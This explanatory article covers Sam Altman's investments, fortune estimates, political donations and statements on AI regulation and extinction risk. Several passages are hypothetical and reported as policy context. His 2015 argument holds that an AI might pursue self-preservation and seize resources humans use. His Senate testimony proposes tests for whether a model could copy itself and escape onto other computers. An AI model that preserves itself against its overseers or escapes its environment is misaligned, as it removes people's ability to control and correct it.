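# Sam Altman's personal fortune, political spending and public statements on AI risk

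## Altman's investments and first warnings about AI, 2005 to 2022

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and investor who has led OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, since 2019. He left Stanford University in 2005 to run Loopt, a start-up whose phone app showed people where their friends were. Loopt was in the first batch of companies at Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives new firms a little money and advice in exchange for shares. Altman became a part-time partner there in 2011 and was its president from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its board dismissed him in November 2023 and took him back five days later. He is a billionaire whose money comes from other companies, and he says he owns no shares in OpenAI. He was warning in public about the dangers of AI before OpenAI existed, and he has since become a political donor.

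### From Loopt to Hydrazine Capital

Most of Altman's wealth is equity, or shares in companies, so it rises and falls with their value. He holds some of it directly and some through venture funds, in which a manager pools investors' money to buy shares in young companies. The fund owns the shares, and each investor owns part of the fund. When the fund sells those shares, its investors get their money back and most of the profit, and the manager usually keeps a cut. This makes a fortune like Altman's hard to estimate from outside, because a filing can show how much of a company his funds own without showing how much of that would ever reach him.

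Loopt raised more than $30 million but never found many users, and the payments firm Green Dot bought it in March 2012 for $43.4 million. Altman received about $5 million, a modest sum by Silicon Valley standards. The next month he and his brother Jack started Hydrazine Capital, a $21 million venture fund that he named after a rocket fuel, as Fore recounts in *Sam Altman reveals the investing advice billionaire Peter Thiel gave him* (2026). Altman put in a large part of his Loopt money, but most of the fund came from his mentor Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder. At least three-quarters of the fund was other people's money.

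He put 75% of the fund, close to $16 million, into Y Combinator companies. He was already a partner at the accelerator, so he could watch founders at work before most outside investors had heard of them. By 2018 several Y Combinator partners had complained to Paul Graham, its co-founder, that Altman was using his position to get first claim on investments.

Later funds were far larger. *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* (Mathews, 2023) reported, based on a public-records request, that the university's endowment had put $105 million into Hydrazine's second fund and $75 million into its fourth, where it was the only outside investor. The endowment also put $18.7 million into Apollo Projects, a vehicle for "moonshots" that Altman set up with his brothers. By 2023 Altman had made around 400 investments, according to The Information.

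Very few of those 400 matter much to the total. Morphy, in *How Sam Altman became a billionaire without equity in OpenAI*, quotes a 2014 blog post in which Altman reviewed his own record. He had made about 40 seed investments (among the first money a company raises) since 2010, and five were worth roughly a hundred times what he had paid. If he had put $10,000 into each company, the five winners would be worth $5 million. The other 35 would be worth $700,000 if they had all doubled, and he would have lost $350,000 if they had all failed. Because an investor can lose no more than he puts in but can gain many times that amount, one or two early stakes in the right company can outweigh hundreds of others. Altman made the tally himself, using the price in each company's latest funding round or offer, not cash from sales. He also wrote that he had done worse in the rounds everybody fought to get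 into than in the ones other investors thought were bad ideas.

### The main bets

One of Altman's early investments was in the payments company Stripe, when few people had heard of it. He invested as one of the first "scouts" for Sequoia Capital, a venture firm that had backed Loopt and gave a handful of founders small sums to invest. The scout fund went on to return a higher multiple of its money than any other fund Sequoia has run.

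The founders of the message-board site Reddit, Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian, were in the same 2005 Y Combinator batch as Loopt. Altman invested in Reddit in 2014, 2015 and 2021. He also ran the company for eight days in 2014, after its chief executive resigned, and sat on its board until 2022. When Reddit filed to go public in February 2024, entities affiliated with him owned 8.7% of it, more than double Huffman's holding, as Massa and Galpotthawela report in *OpenAI's $86 billion valuation isn't even part of Sam Altman's fortune* (2024). At the $6.5 billion valuation then under discussion, that stake was worth about $565 million, but part of it was indirect, and the other investors in his funds had a claim on the proceeds.

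Altman moved beyond small investments with Helion Energy, which wants to build power plants that run on nuclear fusion, the same reaction that makes the sun shine. Nobody has so far shown that a fusion plant can make electricity at a commercial price. Altman recruited Helion into Y Combinator, first invested around 2015 and became chairman of its board that year. He had been running OpenAI for two years when, according to GeekWire, he put $375 million into Helion's $500 million funding round in 2021.

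He put a further $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to the average human lifespan. In 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that he had divided "all my liquid net worth" between Helion and Retro. If that is literally true, his earlier bets had already given him more than half a billion dollars he could spend, and he then staked nearly all of it on two companies whose science might not work, rather than spreading it over 40 seed rounds.

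Altman invested in the other companies, but he co-founded Tools for Humanity, in 2019, with Alex Blania, who became chief executive. The company scans people's eyes to prove that they are human and not software, and it promotes a cryptocurrency, Worldcoin, which it used to attract sign-ups. By 2023 it had scanned two million people and raised $250 million from backers including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Regulators in several countries, including Kenya and France, have investigated or halted the project, mostly over its handling of biometric data.

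### Two estimates in early 2024

Nobody outside Altman's circle had publicly estimated his fortune until March 2024, when the Bloomberg Billionaires Index put it at $2 billion or more. Massa and Galpotthawela attribute $1.2 billion of this to the Hydrazine funds, $434 million to Apollo Projects and the rest to smaller items. Bloomberg left out private companies that do not disclose the size of his holding, such as Elon Musk's Neuralink. A month later Forbes estimated his fortune at about half as much, a figure that Newser's *Sam Altman Joins a Pretty Exclusive Club* (2024) gives as "at least $1 billion". The Jakarta Post (2024) reported that he had entered the magazine's list of billionaires in 2,692nd place, mainly because of his investments in start-ups such as Reddit and Stripe, the latter then worth $65 billion.

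The gap comes almost entirely from the funds. Forbes valued Altman's share of them at about $145 million, as Morphy reports, while Bloomberg's figure for Hydrazine and Apollo together was $1.6 billion. Neither outlet published a reconciliation of the two figures, but most likely Bloomberg, working from regulatory filings, counted most of what the funds held, while Forbes tried to exclude what belonged to Thiel, the University of Michigan and others. Michigan alone had invested nearly $200 million and was entitled to most of the gains on that money. Filings can be very misleading about how much of a fund is Altman's. They showed him owning more than 75% of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invests in young AI companies, although an OpenAI spokesman told Bloomberg that he had put none of his own money into it and would take none of its profits.

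Forbes was probably closer on the funds but too cautious elsewhere. It counted $555 million in direct investments, exactly what Altman had paid for Helion ($375 million) and Retro ($180 million), so it seems to have valued both at cost. It also counted $90 million of property in California and Hawaii. The items Forbes listed add up to $790 million, which leaves a little over $200 million for everything else, presumably including directly held shares in Reddit and Stripe. The total left out any rise in Helion's value since 2021, and court disclosures in 2026 put his Helion stake alone at about $1.65 billion.

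### What he wrote about AI before ChatGPT

In early 2015, while at Y Combinator, Altman published two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence, or SMI. *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) begins with the claim that developing SMI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

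Altman argued that a capable enough AI system might wipe people out even though it "simply doesn't care about us much either way", much as people who wash their hands bear the bacteria no ill will. He reasoned that a program pursues whatever goal its makers give it. Staying in existence helps with almost any goal, and most goals are easier to reach with more resources, including those that people are using. Altman added that as a student in Stanford's AI lab he had seen how often programs reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. He recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as the best treatment of the subject. He did not commit to a timeline, saying that superhuman machine intelligence could be ten years away or a hundred, because progress might look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical". He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to accept the danger but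 dismiss it as remote.

In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman proposed that governments regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence (SMI). Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March. Altman thought technology was generally over-regulated but made an exception where "the survival of humanity is in question". He wrote that regulation would require a new agency because the US government had lost the tech industry's trust. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training an SMI, and companies would periodically show them what their systems could do, though not how they worked. Past a certain checkpoint, the law could confine development to computers with no network connection, require a human to approve each round of self-improvement, and send parts of the code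 to outside reviewers. The first SMI would have to carry rules against harming humanity and detect rival systems without acting against them. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build such rules. He wanted generous funding for groups that complied, especially those doing safety research, and a longer-term plan for coexistence, perhaps through a merger of humans and machines.

This was strict, but it stopped short of licensing, which would require developers to get government permission to build or release AI models above some level of capability. Altman doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidents, since "humans will always be the weak link". He argued that American companies had too big a head start for a little regulation to let another country get there first. He expected the law to work mainly through financing, because venture firms and large companies do not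 want to break major laws. He thanked several people for reading drafts and singled out Dario Amodei, who later joined OpenAI and then became chief executive of its competitor Anthropic.

OpenAI launched in December 2015, with Musk among its founders and $1 billion in pledges. It was partly a response to Google, which had bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind. According to Fortune (2023), the plan was to share OpenAI's work, and even its patents, with the world so that no one company could monopolise AI research. Altman also presented openness as a safety measure. In an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, he said it was likelier that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" than that a single AI would be far more powerful than everything else. If there were only one and it went wrong, he said, nothing could counteract it.

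Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay published the week after OpenAI's launch, accepted that openness made sense if AI improved gradually and the main question was who controlled it. But it argued that openness would be dangerous in a "hard takeoff", in which a system goes from toy to far beyond human ability within weeks, because the first such system would have no equals to hold it in check. The objection is especially strong against Altman, because he had written that year that progress might suddenly go vertical and that what happened with the first superhuman machine intelligence would be very important.

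Funding OpenAI as a nonprofit soon became difficult, because a nonprofit has no owners and so no equity to sell. By 2019 OpenAI had collected $130 million of the pledges, and Altman thought it might need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". That year it set up a commercial arm, controlled by the nonprofit, on what it called a "capped profit" model. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Some employees received profit-participation units, which work much like equity. The company said Altman held none.

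In March 2021 Altman (2021) published *Moore's Law for Everything*, in which he warned of economic danger from AI but did not mention extinction. The title refers to the decades in which computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman expected AI to make most goods cheaper in a similar way by pushing the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. Within five years, he wrote, programs would read legal documents and give medical advice, which they did. Power would move from workers to the owners of capital, and without new policy "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He called the revolution "unstoppable", although in 2015 he had written that humans should fight being displaced by machines.

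His remedy was an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars, and every adult citizen would receive an equal payment. The full rate would apply only once the economy had grown by half. Altman started from $50 trillion in US companies and $30 trillion in private land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and took off 15% for the effect of the tax itself. A 2.5% tax on the resulting $136 trillion would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, which he gave as $13,500. He expected that companies would try to move abroad or stay private, and that voters would keep raising their own payments. He suggested a constitutional amendment to guard against the latter.

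Such a tax would have fallen on fortunes like Altman's, though unevenly. If a company issues 2.5% more shares every year, each existing holder's stake shrinks by a little over a fifth in ten years. Altman's stake in Reddit would have shrunk this way once the company was large enough to qualify. For private companies, he proposed letting the tax accumulate until they went public, and he mentioned only those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Helion, in which he invested $375 million later that year, was not yet selling electricity, so it would probably have fallen below that threshold.

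## The call for licensing and the statement on extinction risk, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 16 May 2023, Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and asked Congress to regulate his industry, including through licensing, which his 2015 proposal had stopped short of. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist who often criticises the AI industry. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation, according to the official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

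### What Altman asked for

Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might use it "to kill all of us", and asked each for two or three rules in plain English. Altman said he would create a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take the licence away. He would also set safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. A model would have to pass these tests before release, and experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the threat of losing a licence and going out of business would give companies an incentive to behave. Altman agreed that the agency should have that power.

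Altman was more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), which suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements". Licensing is much stricter, because the government can refuse a licence, while registration only requires developers to tell it what they are building. In *Questions for the Record* (2023), his written answers to senators five weeks later, Altman supported registration, disclosure and licensing together. He noted that governments already license air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking.

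Altman wanted to exempt small companies, small-scale researchers and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, though he said they might still need some other rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and not for what existing models could do. The licence would therefore have covered nothing OpenAI was then selling. Altman also testified that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so the proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first.

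Suppose a start-up wanted to train a model with ten times the computing power that went into GPT-4. It would check whether the model was above the threshold. If so, it would apply to the agency for a licence, and the agency could require a risk assessment and strong security. After training, the start-up would test whether the model could, for example, copy itself or help someone design a new pathogen. Auditors would compare the results with the agency's standards, and the start-up could release the model only if it passed. If the start-up later broke the rules, the agency could withdraw its licence.

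Much of the licensing proposal depends on its threshold, which Altman left open. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure was the computing power used in training, with a limit that regulators would adjust as algorithms improved, but he preferred a threshold based on what a model could do. Asked for examples, he named the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs and to help create new biological agents.

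A licence to develop a model is hard to base on a capability threshold, because a developer knows in advance how much computing power it will use but learns what the model can do only after training it. Persuasion might also be too low a threshold. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election coming the next year. If GPT-4 was already that persuasive, it might have needed a licence under Altman's test, contrary to what he told Hirono.

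Altman conceded in his written answers that there were "many open questions", including how to define the models covered and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. He did not explain who would choose and pay the auditors, or what withdrawing a licence would achieve once a developer had published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to copy.

### The worst case and the senators' answers

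Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman did not correct him and talked about employment. Marcus then pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Altman replied that he most feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He came closest to mentioning extinction when he told Kennedy that the safety standards should focus on the scenario the senator had described.

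Marcus supported a new agency. He wanted a safety review, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, before any company released a system to 100 million people, and a regulator that could recall products afterwards. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as its use in elections, rather than the technology itself. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, though she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one might be needed.

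Hawley doubted that an agency would work because he thought regulated industries usually end up controlling their regulators. He preferred to let people who had been harmed sue AI companies. Blumenthal was open to an agency but warned that companies would "run circles around" one that lacked money and scientific expertise. Finding that expertise is a serious problem for licensing, since most of the people who could judge the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run such an agency, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. He also told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI.

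Hawley also asked about an open letter, which Marcus had signed, calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman opposed the pause. He thought safety tests and audits mattered more than a "calendar-clock pause", and asked what developers would do when the six months ran out. But he expected that OpenAI would someday find something it did not understand and would need to stop.

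### "Governance of superintelligence" and the extinction statement

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) on OpenAI's website. They defined superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI" and thought it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields within ten years. They wanted the leading developers to coordinate, and suggested that governments could set up a joint project or developers could agree to limit how much AI capabilities grew each year. Altman had just rejected a six-month pause, but a yearly limit could also have slowed OpenAI down.

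The three also wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. The new body would cover any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for safety and restrict how widely a developer released a model. Companies could start by adopting some of these measures voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them. The three hoped that tracking computing power and energy use would make this workable.

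The proposed agency would be much stronger than the IAEA, which inspects and reports but leaves national regulators to license reactors. The IAEA also depends on governments letting its inspectors in. North Korea expelled them in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that the IAEA model had already failed. An AI agency's work would also be harder because software is far easier to copy and hide than uranium, although the data centres that train the largest models are hard to conceal.

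Altman and his co-authors wanted to exempt models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics, objected to this exemption in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (2023). She argued that OpenAI was in effect denying that AI was a product like any other, while asking governments to help it keep its hold on the market. Her reading goes further than the proposal, which did not rule out ordinary regulation for weaker models. But she was right that the strict rules would apply to future systems and not affect OpenAI's existing business.

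On 30 May Altman signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". The center's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists as signatories Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Several of Altman's colleagues signed too. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

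The statement gives no probability or date for extinction and doesn't explain how it might happen. It also recommends no policy, so a signatory could support licensing, a pause or neither. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it, and so could someone who put it at 50%, because even a small chance of everyone dying may deserve priority. The centre's press release was headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about the size of the risk, but the signatories had endorsed only a claim about its priority. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that the statement was short so that experts who disagreed on specifics could sign it, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. Altman's signature shows that he still took extinction seriously, but not how likely he thought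 it was.

### Would licensing protect OpenAI?

Many critics suspected that Altman wanted licensing because it would keep competitors out. Complying with a licence costs a small company roughly as much as a large one, so the burden on the small company is greater. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Vice that OpenAI and Google could use the rules to slow emerging competitors that lacked the money and lawyers to comply. The economist Joshua Gans said that the delay and risk involved in getting a licence could discourage investment in start-ups, especially if incumbents had helped to write the criteria. He offered this as one possible reason for a company to call for its own regulation, which he thought companies rarely did.

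Venture capitalists were blunter. At a conference in September 2023, Bill Gurley of the firm Benchmark had the audience shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). He described how Verizon and Comcast had lobbied for a Pennsylvania law that protected them from a wireless start-up in which Benchmark had invested. He thought AI incumbents were attacking open-source models because those models were the biggest threat to their business. Marc Andreessen, whose firm had invested in Altman's eye-scanning company, had warned in June of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". Mollman noted that such investors themselves profit when start-ups can challenge the leaders.

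Altman had already answered the charge when Senator Peter Welch asked him about the dangers of a new agency. He said it could slow American companies so much that China or another country overtook them, and that it could impose burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company could not. He wanted the pressure to be "on us", on Google and on the few other leading companies, without slowing start-ups or open-source projects.

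Altman's exemption protects small companies that want to stay well behind the leaders. It does much less for a company trying to catch up, which would need a licence just as it became a serious competitor. Open-source projects would face the same problem as their models improved. In 2015 Altman had argued that many AIs would be safer than one, but he now accepted that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He told Booker that one benefit was that regulators would have fewer companies to watch.

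There is some evidence for the critics' suspicion. In March 2023 Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research openly, and that competition was so far a stronger reason than safety for keeping its models closed. But Sutskever was explaining a company decision, and Altman had called for regulation in 2015, before OpenAI existed or had a lead to protect. Altman may well have believed in the danger and also seen that OpenAI could tolerate the rules. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including the Trump adviser David Sacks made much the same charge about the two companies' warnings on downloadable models.

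### Europe and California

The European Union was already drafting the AI Act, which sorted AI systems by risk and put the strictest requirements on those classed as high-risk. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told journalists in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," he told *Time*, as quoted by Quartz. He told Reuters that the current draft "would be overregulating" but he had heard it would be "pulled back", as DW (2023) reported. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, defended the law as balanced. On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave", according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to 'leave Europe' over AI regulations* (2023).

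The remark was less contradictory than it seemed, because Altman had asked the Senate for strict rules on future models, while the European draft could have imposed them on existing ones. But it does show that he found it much easier to support regulation that would not yet affect OpenAI's products.

OpenAI had been making a similar case in private. In June 2023 *Time* published documents showing that the company had lobbied European officials the previous year over the AI Act. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, and the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify them that way. Other firms had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's influence on the outcome is uncertain. The final Act took effect in stages from August 2024. It presumes that a general-purpose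 model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, the kind of threshold Altman had described to Ossoff as the easiest. Developers of such models must notify regulators and test for serious risks, but do not need a licence.

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that resembled parts of Altman's proposal. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, which left out nearly all start-ups. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. Unlike Altman's proposal, the bill would not have required them to get a licence.

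OpenAI opposed the bill. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He wrote that rules for the most advanced models should come from the federal government rather than a "patchwork of state laws", partly for national security reasons. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any specific provision and that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. He agreed that Congress should act but doubted that it would.

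Kwon's federal argument is consistent with Altman's testimony, which called for a national agency and international standards, not state laws. But Congress had not created such an agency, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the bill closest to becoming law in favour of a federal law that did not exist. Altman did not sign the letter. A week later he announced that OpenAI would let the US AI Safety Institute test its models before release, and wrote that it was important for this to happen "at the national level". The agreement was voluntary, and the institute had no power to block a release.

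Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them. This objection was closer to IBM's position at the 2023 hearing than to Altman's. Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, at a hearing about winning the global AI race (Fortune, 2025).

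## Donations, Stargate and lighter regulation, from December 2024

On 13 December 2024 Altman said he would give $1 million of his own money to Donald Trump's inaugural fund, which pays for inauguration events. Until that autumn he had given almost entirely to Democrats. Within five months he had appeared at Trump's White House to announce a $500 billion data-centre venture and had told the Senate that requiring government approval before AI releases would be "disastrous".

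### What Altman gave

Most of the sums below come from federal and California filings, as reported in The Daily Dot's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman only donated to two senators in 2023*, Massoglia (2025), *Money in Politics Roundup*, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn't Like the Attention Its Co-Founder's Political Donations Are Getting*, and SomaliScan, a website that republishes official records. The table leaves out some small gifts.

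| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Campaign against Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage | $450 |
| 2016–2017 | Scott Wiener and Buffy Wicks, Democrats running for the California legislature | $2,500 each |
| 2018 | Gavin Newsom, Democrat, for governor of California | at least $10,000 |
| 2018 | Eleni Kounalakis, Democrat, for lieutenant governor | at least $7,300 |
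| 2018 | Alyse Galvin (independent) and Patrick McHenry (Republican), for Congress | $2,700 each |
| 2020 | American Bridge, a Democratic group | $250,000 |
| 2020 | Joe Biden's presidential campaign | more than $100,000 |
| 2020 | All federal recipients, including the two above | more than $700,000 |
| 2022 | Michael Shellenberger, independent, for governor of California | at least $32,400 |
| 2022 | All federal recipients | about $224,000 |
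| 2023 | Biden's re-election | $200,000 |
| 2023 | Senators Maria Cantwell (Democrat) and Kyrsten Sinema (independent) | $3,300 each |
| October 2024 | Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, Republicans | $3,300 each |
| December 2024 | Trump's inaugural fund | $1 million |
| 2025 | Mark Warner Victory Fund (Democratic) | $7,000 |
| 2025 | Democratic Party of Virginia | $6,600 |
| 2025 | Senators Thom Tillis and Mike Rounds, and Representatives Brett Guthrie and Darin LaHood, Republicans | $3,500 each |

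In 2020 Altman gave to five of Biden's rivals for the Democratic nomination, including Kamala Harris and Andrew Yang. He gave to Biden only in the last month before the election. Much of the rest went to the Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

The Daily Dot put Altman's donations for 2023 at just under $300,000, which is probably too high. Its total included about $41,000 to the Democratic National Committee and another $41,000 to party committees in 39 states and Washington, D.C. These were most likely shares of his gift to Biden's joint fundraising committee, which divides large cheques between the candidate and the party. SomaliScan lists a payment of $1,021 on the same day as a $100,000 gift to the joint committee, and forty payments of that size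 come to almost exactly $41,000. If the Daily Dot did count this money twice, Altman gave about $207,000 that year.

In 2023 he also informally helped Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Biden for the nomination. He does not seem to have donated to Phillips's campaign, since The Daily Dot found that he had given to only two members of Congress, Cantwell and Sinema. Matt Krisiloff, who had worked with Altman in OpenAI's early days, co-founded a super PAC for Phillips but said Altman had no part in it.

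Altman's small gifts often went to people with power over AI policy. Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee when he gave to her. Cruz was its senior Republican in October 2024 and became chairman after his party won the Senate. A gift of $3,300 is trivial in a Texas Senate race, so Altman was most likely seeking goodwill.

The inaugural gift was about 300 times as large, and Massoglia calls it Altman's biggest direct political contribution. Altman said Trump would lead the country into the age of AI and that he was "eager to support his efforts to ensure America stays ahead", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's Altman will donate $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund*. Meta and Amazon had announced gifts of the same size that week. Altman also had reason to want good relations with Trump because Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, had become one of Trump's closest advisers, though Altman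 said he was "not that worried" about Musk's influence.

Altman had called Trump a threat to the country in 2016. Two days after the inauguration, he posted that watching Trump more carefully had changed his mind and that he had not thought enough for himself before. When two Democratic senators wrote to him about the donation, he replied that nobody had sent him such a letter when he was donating to Democrats.

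Altman gave to both parties in 2025. In March he hosted a fundraiser for Warner, a Virginia Democrat who had written bills to regulate AI. He gave $14,000 to the four Republicans that year and between $7,000 and $13,600 to Warner and the Virginia Democrats. The Democratic total is uncertain because the fund may have passed part of the first Democratic gift on to the state party. On 4 July he wrote on X that the Democratic Party had moved away from him and that he now felt "politically homeless". He believed in "technocapitalism", by which he meant encouraging people to get rich and then spreading the wealth widely. Fortune (2025) described the post as part of a wider move to the right among Silicon Valley's elite.

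On 3 June 2026, after a meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders, Altman said he did not plan to give money in that year's midterm elections. 新浪财经's *OpenAI首席执行官称自己不打算为2026年美国中期选举捐* (2026), a Chinese news flash, reports that he defended those in the industry who did. He argued that OpenAI had to be able to fight back if competitors pooled money against it, though he would rather see money leave politics altogether. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview with Politico in October, reports that he said he no longer gave to any candidate. Transformer lists no donations from him, which fits what he said, but it tracked donations by OpenAI staff in only a few races important to AI policy.

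### Gifts by his company and his colleagues

Much larger sums came from people and companies close to Altman. A week before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, the eye-scanning company he co-founded and chairs, gave $5 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. Massoglia found no other federal contribution by the company. The Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) lists Altman among AI interests that gave "millions more" to the super PAC and the inaugural fund. His personal share was the $1 million. The $5 million came from a company with outside investors, though as chairman he almost certainly had a say in the donation.

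Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in September 2025. They gave another $25 million that year to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports candidates of both parties who favour light regulation of AI. When the network launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it would have $100 million. Its filing with the Federal Election Commission shows that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025, so the Brockmans had supplied about half of its money.

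The network had announced a second $25 million from the couple for 2026, but it never came. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June Brockman told OpenAI staff he felt "terrible" about how much the super PAC had distracted them and had no plans to give more. Some employees had been giving to politicians who backed AI regulation. According to Transformer, OpenAI staff gave $53,050 to Scott Wiener, who had written the California safety bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, and $50,000 to Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored a similar law. Leading the Future, which opposed Bores when he ran for Congress, and Public First, a rival network whose donors include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, spent a combined $21.3 million on his primary alone, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

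On 1 June 2026, OpenAI stated in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It added that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI", and that it neither directed Leading the Future nor had visibility into its operations. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had taken part in early conversations about founding the network, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Gizmodo.

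The company's denial also did not cover committees that campaign for ballot measures. OpenAI had founded and funded one to support a child-safety measure in California, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks corporate influence on government. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI also spent $5.01 million on federal lobbying, which is legally separate from giving to campaigns.

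The super PACs achieved less than their donors had hoped. Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, as public anger over data centres and jobs grew. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans they backed lost. Altman had told Politico the month before that spending on politics would not make people feel better about AI.

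### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the day after the inauguration, Altman joined Trump, Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison and SoftBank's chief executive Masayoshi Son at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture to build data centres for OpenAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, were the other initial investors. Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip designer Arm were technology partners. The companies said they would invest $500 billion over four years and start spending $100 billion immediately.

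The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI each planned to put $19 billion into Stargate, and Oracle and MGX about $7 billion between them. The total, about $45 billion, was 9% of the $500 billion target and less than half of the supposedly immediate $100 billion. Loans and other investors would have to supply the rest. OpenAI was losing money, so it also had to raise its own share. In March, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, so it was likely to pay for part of OpenAI's contribution as well as its own.

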